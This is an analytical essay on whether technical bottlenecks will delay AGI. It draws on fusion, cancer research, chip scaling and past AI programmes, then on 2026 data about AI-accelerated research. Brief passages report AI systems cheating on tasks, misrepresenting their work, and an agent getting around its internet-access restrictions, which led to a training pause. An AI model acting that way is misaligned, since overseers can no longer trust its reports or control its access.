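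Energy research as a whole followed a similar course. *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D* reports that the government spent nearly $172 billion in 2005 dollars between 1961 and 2008, almost 24% of it from 1974 to 1980. That is about $5.9 billion a year in those seven years and $3.2 billion a year in the others.

Fusion received much less money than its planners asked for, but full funding might not have produced a power plant by 1990. The plan's dates were forecasts about machines that nobody had built. The Manhattan Project had a firmer scientific basis and still cost 15 times its first estimate.

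Fusion research also has long serial steps. Designers began work on JET, a large European experiment, in 1973, and it first operated in 1983. More money could have paid for several designs at once, but engineers would still have had to see how one generation of machines behaved before they could confidently design the next.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has fallen behind schedule despite heavy funding. Levin and Maas put its projected cost at just under $2 billion a year for 12 years, almost five times their figure for the Human Genome Project. In 2006, its sponsors planned to start it up in 2016. Under a 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034.

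Defective parts, the pandemic and an agreement to share manufacturing among many countries all contributed to ITER's delay of almost two decades. Many of these are management problems, so the delay is not good evidence that the physics is too hard. It does show that a project with a large budget can still run very late.

Fusion research has also achieved a lot on the money it had. In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a pellet of fuel by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was still far from producing more energy than it used, as a power plant must.

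More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but nobody has tried the well-funded programme, so we can't know how much of the delay it would have removed. The evidence also falls well short of showing that money was the only problem.

### Cancer before its causes were known

When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, had said that an all-out effort to cure cancer at that time would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

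He was right that basic knowledge was missing. Researchers did not report until 1976 that a gene that can cause cancer has a normal counterpart in healthy cells. The National Cancer Institute's budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $7 billion in 2023, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. Yet the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third and is now more than a quarter below its 1971 level, largely because fewer people smoke.

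One type of leukaemia shows how research can speed up once scientists understand the cause of a disease. In 1960, two scientists in Philadelphia reported an abnormal chromosome in patients with the disease. Researchers didn't work out until the 1980s that the abnormality produces a faulty enzyme, which makes the cancer cells multiply. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the enzyme, went from its first trial in patients in 1998 to US approval in 2001, in under three years.

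Public money paid for much of the biology behind treatments like this, so the war on cancer was not a waste. But it produced that knowledge far more slowly than its supporters had hoped.

Cancer is also many diseases, and a treatment for one may do nothing for another. If AGI needs a separate solution to each of the six problems on Yarrow Bouchard's list, progress toward it might resemble progress against cancer as a whole. If one idea would solve most of them, progress might be more like the development of imatinib, where quick success followed a long wait.

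### Paying more for the same pace

Governments started most of these projects, but commercial demand has driven research on computer chips for more than fifty years. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as it had in the early 1970s.

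Their measure is simple:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. An earlier version of their paper (2017) estimated that research productivity fell about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. At the rate for chips, research effort had to double roughly every ten years to keep growth steady. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed.

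The history of chips supports the redirection argument, because the industry met one technical obstacle after another and funding continued until engineers overcame them. But the extra effort only kept progress at the same rate.

Forecasts that extrapolate from past AI trends also depend on budgets continuing to grow quickly, so only spending beyond that growth can make up for a blocker.

Research productivity can fall even if each new idea is no harder to find, because some of the extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly in chips because research effort rose rapidly and researchers used up the easier ideas sooner.

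### When a supplier falls behind

A product that an industry buys from others can also hold it up. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, give the example of electric cars. Engineers kept improving the electronics and other parts, but batteries stored too little energy. The Toyota Prius, which went on sale in 1997, still relied mainly on a petrol engine. Inventors had developed the first lithium-ion batteries in 1973, and these batteries eventually made it possible to mass-produce fully electric cars.

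Acemoglu and colleagues studied 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007 to see how common such bottlenecks are. They measured how fast productivity grew among each industry's suppliers and how much that growth varied among them. A doubling of the variance was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points slower in the industry that bought from those suppliers. The researchers calculated that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

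Fernald and Piga (2023) dispute these results in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, objecting that the productivity data look very different from other datasets. They repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data and found that uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They conclude that the harm from uneven progress is an intriguing idea but falls "short of proven fact". That seems fair, because the battery example is convincing but we can't tell from it how large the effect is across the economy.

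If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the end of a bottleneck should bring a burst of growth, because progress elsewhere has piled up unused. They call this prediction strong and perhaps even rash, as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. If the same applies to AI, a bottleneck could delay AGI for years, and progress could then be very fast because better chips, data and coding tools would be ready to use. Slow progress during the bottleneck would therefore be weak evidence of slow progress afterwards.

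### Which projects people remember

People tend to choose famous projects as precedents, and success helps make a project famous. For example, all five precedents that Levin and Maas chose for AGI succeeded.

Comparing AGI only with the COVID-19 vaccines leaves out HIV, which has been much harder to vaccinate against. In 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since had a known virus, a clear goal and billions of dollars, but there is still no approved vaccine. HIV mutates very quickly, and the immune system almost never clears it without help, so researchers had almost no natural recoveries to imitate.

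Sponsors also prefer projects that already look feasible. Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could probably be built in time for the war. This preference makes it hard to tell what the money achieved.

Suppose that 50 of 100 research problems are ready to solve and 50 are not. Within ten years, researchers solve 80% of the ready problems and 10% of the others, and extra money changes neither rate. Sponsors can usually tell which problems are ready, so they fund 40 of those and 10 of the others.

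| | Ready to solve | Not ready | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 10 | 33 of 50, or 66% |
| Not funded | 10 | 40 | 12 of 50, or 24% |

In this example, funded problems are nearly three times as likely to have a solution, even though the money has no effect. Real funding does have some effect, but simply comparing funded and unfunded projects would exaggerate it.

The bias can also make money look less useful than it is. Governments keep funding cancer research because people keep getting cancer, but they stopped funding the genome project when it was finished. The problems with the largest total budgets therefore include many that have gone unsolved for decades.

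Because of this, three successes out of five don't imply a 60% chance that money would overcome a blocker to AGI. Details of what happened within a project are better evidence, because they depend less on how people chose the project. For instance, extra volunteers could not have made the second vaccine dose work sooner, and that would still be true if the vaccine had failed.

These cases also don't show whether AI research today is more like nuclear physics in 1942 or cancer research in 1971. The sun shows that fusion is possible, but engineers still had to find a way to do it on Earth. The same problem applies to the argument some people make that AGI must be within reach because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. The bomb's designers had better guidance, because they could measure how uranium behaved and estimate how much they needed. AI companies can make similar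 estimates for a larger training run, but not for teaching a model to learn on the job.

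## What happened to earlier bottlenecks in AI?

In the 1980s, the US and Japanese governments each funded a ten-year program to develop machine intelligence. Neither program achieved it, and the methods that later worked came from much cheaper research.

### Two programmes that missed their goal

The US military research agency DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a plan to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together. The resulting machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person.

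The hardware research went fairly well and helped make computers with many processors practical. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The biggest disappointments were the two technologies that had looked most promising, expert systems and computer vision. Researchers could build the parts of an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, but could not combine them into one general program. In computer vision, nobody found a reliable way to turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of a scene. DARPA cancelled its driverless vehicle and its assistant for fighter pilots, and moved the money towards faster computing in general.

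Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft. Apollo's engineers already had, or were close to having, every component they needed, so extra resources could bring a late one back on schedule. Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had invented, and its managers could not plan for those.

The difference between speech and vision supports this explanation, because the same agency funded both over the same years. Speech researchers already had statistical models that improved steadily with more recordings and faster computers, while vision researchers had no comparable method that worked outside narrow tasks.

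Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Its planners thought of intelligence largely as logical deduction, so they set out to build computers that could make huge numbers of deductions at once.

The engineers largely succeeded at that. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a theorem-proving program whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. But the major software ran only on the project's own machines, and a government committee concluded that companies could not sell the results within a few years. The budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in the 1991 fiscal year to ¥1.3 billion in 1993, and the staff from about 590 to 90.

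Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but thought it might become enormous. There has been little sign of that since. A New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, pointed out that the project did train many engineers. It also said that Japan's willingness to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability, because the project did not change direction when the computer industry did. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* blamed the fixed phases and milestones, which suited industrial development better than basic research.

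The redirection argument depends on researchers and investors recognizing the obstacle. The Fifth Generation's planners were confident that the obstacle was slow deduction, and they succeeded in speeding it up, but faster deduction was not what AI lacked.

The two programmes together cost about $1.4 billion, and OpenAI has committed roughly 35 times as much to computing power for 2026. A larger budget could have paid for a wider range of approaches, including neural networks, which DARPA's vision researchers mostly did not use.

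### Labelled images and graphics processors

The method that eventually transformed computer vision was available while Strategic Computing was running. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published papers showing that an algorithm called backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, explains that for decades such networks could not consistently beat other methods because they needed far more training examples and computing power.

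Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began working on the shortage of examples in 2006, when most of her field was trying to improve algorithms. She wanted a collection of labelled photographs covering every kind of object. By her account, the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. Her team calculated that students paid $10 an hour would need 90 years to build the collection.

Then a student told her about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for a few cents each. With their help, the team finished the first version of the collection, called ImageNet, in two and a half years. It had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Labelling could be done almost entirely in parallel, because nobody has to label one photograph before another. Once Li had found the right way to spend it, a modest amount of money was enough to speed up the work a lot.

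Computing power came from the video-game industry. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other calculations. Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, trained a network called AlexNet on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom. In 2012, it won the annual ImageNet contest by almost 11 percentage points. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

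Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the boom to three people, Hinton among them, who persisted with unorthodox ideas despite criticism. That seems more accurate for the creation of ImageNet, the image dataset, than for the use of graphics processors to train networks. A Swiss laboratory had already won four smaller image contests in 2011 with a network trained on graphics processors, so someone else would probably have trained one on ImageNet before long. It is harder to name anyone else who was about to build ImageNet.

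Money was still essential, but little of it was spent to remove the bottleneck. Gamers paid for the chips, and millions of people put photographs on the web for their own reasons. A Canadian research institute had supported Hinton's work on neural networks since 2004, at modest cost. Technology companies made their large investments after 2012, when the method clearly worked.

DARPA would have struggled to train AlexNet twenty years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4.7 × 10^17 calculations. The world's fastest computer in June 1993, a Connection Machine made by a company that Strategic Computing had supported, did about 6 × 10^10 calculations a second on a standard test. At that speed, a single training run would have taken about three months. Krizhevsky's cards took less than a week, and he adjusted and retrained his network repeatedly for a year. DARPA could perhaps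 have bought enough machines to do the same, but it would have had to know what to train, and it could not have collected millions of photographs from the web, which hardly existed.

The winning model's accuracy in the ImageNet contest rose from 71.8% in 2010 to 97.3% in 2017, when the organizers ended it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new set of test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original ones. The models were worse at recognizing objects than their original scores suggested, but the progress was real, because the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones.

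### The shortage of text

Language models are trained on text, and several researchers warned that it would run out. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

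The concern was reasonable. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, 50 times as many. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2027.

The forecast changed partly because developers could get more out of the same text. They found that carefully filtered web pages were about as useful as books and other edited writing, and that a model could read the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for the value of repetition:

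effective text = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

Training a model on the same text four times helps about as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much text, so the first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. Training on it 40 times is equivalent to having only about 15 times as much text, and no number of repeats is equivalent to more than about 16 times as much. Repetition therefore postpones the shortage of text by a few years at most.

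Since then, companies have relied more on data that models produce themselves, especially through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models get worse when each generation learns from the last one's output, gradually losing the rarer kinds of text. This result applies mainly to unfiltered output. A program that rejects wrong answers adds information that the model did not have.

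Chan, Winter and colleagues still expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. They think AI research is well placed to cope with this shortage, because AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it helped. In fields such as biology, models may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

The expected shortage of training text is the strongest example in the history of AI supporting the redirection argument. Epoch AI published an estimate of the shortage years in advance, and companies with large budgets found another source of training data before the text ran out. However, they could do so quickly because reinforcement learning was already well developed and because answers in mathematics and code can be checked automatically.

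### Puzzles designed to resist scaling

In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing answers should not help. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows.

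For years, scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark barely rose as models grew larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In June 2024, Chollet helped launch a competition with more than $1 million in prizes, arguing that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. Six months later, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, then released harder tests.

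| Test | Released | Early score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% |

The first two scores for Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, come from the company's own table. ARC Prize measured the third itself.

Early on, larger models alone did not solve the puzzles. Scores jumped in 2024 mainly because of reasoning models. Using more computing power to answer also helped, but less. o3 needed about 172 times as much computing power to raise its score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

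Some of the training also targeted the test. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported in *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis* that a Google model used the correct number codes for the puzzles' colours, although its instructions had not mentioned colours. This suggests the model had seen many similar puzzles in training. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise from 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 came from such practice.

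The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Its score should not have fallen so far if it had acquired a general ability to work out new rules, because ARC Prize had checked that ordinary people could solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. By then, AI had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 without solving the research problem behind it.

Practice on old puzzles is less useful for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it efficiently. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026 and Astra scored 62.7% in September, so this test may also be nearly solved within a year or so, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1. That is a reason to be cautious about treating a new benchmark as evidence of a lasting obstacle.

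Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software connecting it to the games. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models because it came from ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company. The software behind the 99.9% score used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory during a game. Better memory management apparently removed nearly all of Astra's remaining errors. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI.

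### Learning after deployment

Working memory is one way around the problem of continual learning, which researchers have known about since at least 1989. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly forgot the first.

This happens because a neural network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) tried to protect the old knowledge in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a network to reduce this total:

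error on the new task + k × the sum, over all weights, of F × (w − w₀)²

Here w is the current value of a weight, w₀ is its value after the earlier tasks, and F measures how much those tasks depend on that weight. The penalty lets training change unimportant weights freely but discourages changes to important ones. A large k protects old skills but slows the learning of new ones. With this method, one network could learn ten Atari games in turn, but it played them less well than ten separate networks did.

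In late 2026, companies mostly work around the problem, for example with long records and notes, which leave the model's weights unchanged. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this works well over the course of a game. They are much weaker evidence that it would work in a job that takes months, where a worker picks up habits and judgement that are hard to write down.

Another workaround is to retrain often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, updates the model that suggests code as people type. Cursor releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next version on the results, all within about two hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model does learn after deployment, but Cursor gets more than 400 million requests a day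 and finds out immediately whether a suggestion was good. A model helping with one long research project gets very little feedback, and most of it comes late. Neither workaround yet amounts to the learning on the job that Patel described.

### Long tasks without mistakes

Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to have little economic value, the most likely reason would be poor reliability. Reliability is harder to achieve on longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. To finish 1,000 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

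A model that can find and fix its own mistakes does not need to be nearly as accurate. If it fixes nine out of ten, a 1% error rate per step has the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In software development, tests can do much of this checking automatically by showing whether the code runs.

Models are still unreliable at long tasks, even in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They also say that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a model to check its own results, because the model may report success when it has failed.

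### Removed or bypassed?

| Obstacle | Who pointed it out | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General expert systems and machine vision | DARPA, 1983 | Bypassed by networks that learn from examples |
| Fast logical deduction | Japanese government, 1982 | Removed, but AI did not depend on it |
| Too few labelled images | Li, 2006 | Removed |
| Too little computing power for neural networks | Researchers in the field, by the 1990s | Removed for vision by 2012 |
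| Too little training text | Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Bypassed where programs can check answers |
| Learning new rules from a few examples | Chollet, 2019 | Two benchmarks nearly solved, general ability disputed |
| Continual learning | McCloskey and Cohen, 1989 | Partly bypassed, not solved |
| Reliability on long tasks | Sutskever, 2023 | Improving, not solved |

Researchers removed three of these eight obstacles and bypassed two, and three are still at least partly in place. As with the projects in other fields, the proportions depend on which cases are on the list. The bypasses are more informative because they are relevant to the delay argument's third premise, that no other work can replace the blocker. A different method made most of the work on expert systems and hand-designed vision programs unnecessary, although DARPA's planners could reasonably have said in 1983 that machines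 would need better versions of both.

Getting around a bottleneck can still take a long time. Companies found a substitute for much of the missing text within about two years of the first forecast, but AlexNet came 29 years after Strategic Computing began. In both cases, researchers had the basic method well before it solved the problem. Progress in vision was mostly held up by a lack of data and cheap computing power, both of which AI companies can now buy in far larger amounts than DARPA could. If the method for continual learning already exists in some neglected paper, these companies could probably test and scale it within a few years. If nobody has thought of it yet, we can infer little from these cases about how long it will take to find.

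## Do blockers show up in today's measurements and forecasts?

If slow steps limit AI research, AI should by now have made coding much faster but AI progress only a little faster. The most detailed data come from ordinary software development, where researchers can follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

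The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes code as people type, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
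| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At that elasticity, and with equal weight on the two inputs in the earlier averaging formula, an unlimited supply of one input would raise output by only 26%.

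Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may adopt one because they are about to start a big project. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. They also found that adopters and the comparison group had followed similar trends before adoption.

In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose only moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. People may need time to discover new apps, or the extra apps may not be very good.

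This is good evidence of bottlenecks in software, but the 30% is not an estimate for AI research. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what an AI researcher writes. That code doesn't need customers or a public release, although someone usually still has to check it and run the experiment.

### Do developers work faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save time.

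METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate the gain. METR thinks developers probably got a larger speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

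Surveys give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which the company's own staff said about four times. There is good reason to discount such answers, because participants in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. But the 20% slowdown is a poor guide to late 2026, since it was measured with tools that are more than a year old.

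### Has AI progress itself sped up?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, even though its engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. The company benefits from looking fast, so this finding is more credible than most of what it reports about itself. AI could still have produced a smaller but substantial speedup, such as 1.5 times.

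By Amdahl's law, if coding really became eight times faster and research as a whole became less than twice as fast, coding took up less than 57% of research time beforehand. If coding became only three times faster, because much of the extra code was of little value, the limit is 75%. Neither result is surprising, so Anthropic's finding fits either a large blocker or a modest one combined with a lot of unimportant code.

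In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks as flat. That is roughly what we would expect if the models were improving at everything except the slow steps, but it is one person's reading of one company's chart. OpenAI draws a more optimistic conclusion in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), where it says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

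Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on the index sped up in 2024 and has been steady since, even though AI took over most of the coding at some laboratories during that time.

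Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that let us calculate what the index would have done without any help from AI. They use a value of 6.5 for how strongly the index responds to more computing power or more efficient training:

index points per year = 6.5 × (ln of yearly growth in training compute + ln of yearly growth in efficiency)

If the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of efficiency gains, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, the index should rise by about 24 points a year. It has actually risen by 14 to 16 points a year, which suggests no acceleration.

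This test's weak point is that good estimates of training compute since 2024 are scarce. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If training compute had stopped growing while efficiency grew ninefold a year, the index would have risen by about 14 points a year, the same as the actual trend. Efficiency progress could therefore have doubled in speed without changing the trend, if growth in the size of training runs slowed at the same time.

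### Budgets and pauses

A steady index is also hard to interpret because companies have increased nearly everything they put into research. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the supply of AI chips has grown even faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without the extra people, chips and AI assistance. Money may already be making up for a blocker, as the redirection argument predicts, but the index would be just as steady if there were no blocker and AI didn't help much.

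The safety pauses of 2026 make the most recent data even harder to interpret. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

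At a rate of 15 index points a year, a three-month delay to the best model takes nearly four points off the year's measured gain. Someone looking only at the index in early 2027 could easily mistake a delay chosen out of caution for a technical obstacle.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more general reason not to judge by speed alone. In his model, whether improvements build on one another depends on this ratio:

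R = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next model) / rate at which research gets harder

A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. A blocker would lower the share of the improvement that reaches the next model, for instance because people can't review AI's work fast enough. In the simplest version, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that the blockers have gone. An R slightly above 1 would also be hard to notice at first.

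As in Ord's work on generation time, the length of each development cycle limits how fast gains build up. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, an initial gain can't double in less than about ten months, no matter how much research the company does. A three-month cycle would cut that minimum to about five months. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and nobody has yet measured R.

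### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues do attempt a rough measurement. They ask how much one extra point on Epoch AI's index must raise research productivity for the acceleration to become self-sustaining. Their condition is:

r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here g is the increase in research productivity from one more index point, and r, the returns to research effort, is the long-run percentage gain in AI efficiency from 1% more research. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if g is above about 15%. At that level, one extra point makes research 15% more productive, which eventually makes training about 15% more efficient, enough to raise the index by another point.

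Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and the evidence that AI sped up engineers was inconclusive. Claude models have gained 16 points since then. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The table shows the same calculation with the lower survey figures.

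| Speedup from AI over 16 points | Gain in productivity per point | Further points that each point leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.1 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.3 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.6 |

To reach the threshold on average over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. The feedback still matters below the threshold. If each point gained leads to 0.6 further points, and those lead to more in turn, one point gained from new chips or researchers eventually becomes more than two.

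Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the work of engineers, who are only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of research spending and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labor productivity makes research about 1.6 times as productive, or only 3% per index point. A blocker would enter this calculation as a lower σ, which would reduce the gain further.

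But an average can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI's contribution rose from nothing to a twofold speedup over the first 12 points, and from twofold to fourfold over the last four. Each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been growing, and Chan, Winter and colleagues take the calculation as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. They may be right, but nobody has published the figures for individual models that would confirm it.

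The threshold also depends on r. It would be about 8% if r were 1.9, which is below the 9% estimate, and about 31% if r were 0.5. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests research effort is growing faster than before. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, r is now below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

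### What are the returns to research?

The best-known estimates of r come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025). They compared growth in the number of research papers with growth in the efficiency of AI software in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. If r is 2, doubling the total research done makes the software four times as efficient.

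Chan, Winter and colleagues put the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. These are above 1, the threshold for progress to keep accelerating after full automation if nothing else held it back. The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals of about 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

The estimates rest on several assumptions:

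- The number of papers in a field measures the research that improved it. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as a way of connecting layers that came from computer vision.
- Software efficiency improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, and they suspect that reasoning models may have sped progress up.
- The gains came from research and not from extra computing power. The two grew together, and some improvements work well only in large models, so r may be lower when the supply of chips is fixed.
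- Any number of researchers can work at once, without the kind of cap that Trammell proposes.

The estimates also leave out most improvements made after pre-training, which would push the true value up. Ho and Whitfill also tried replacing paper counts with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power. With logarithmic growth rates of 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and two-thirds of the weight on computing power, r is about 0.96.

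The estimates depend more on how experiments are treated than on the choice of method. All of these values apply when every research input grows. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the computing power for experiments stays the same, only the researchers' share of the inputs grows, about a third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6.

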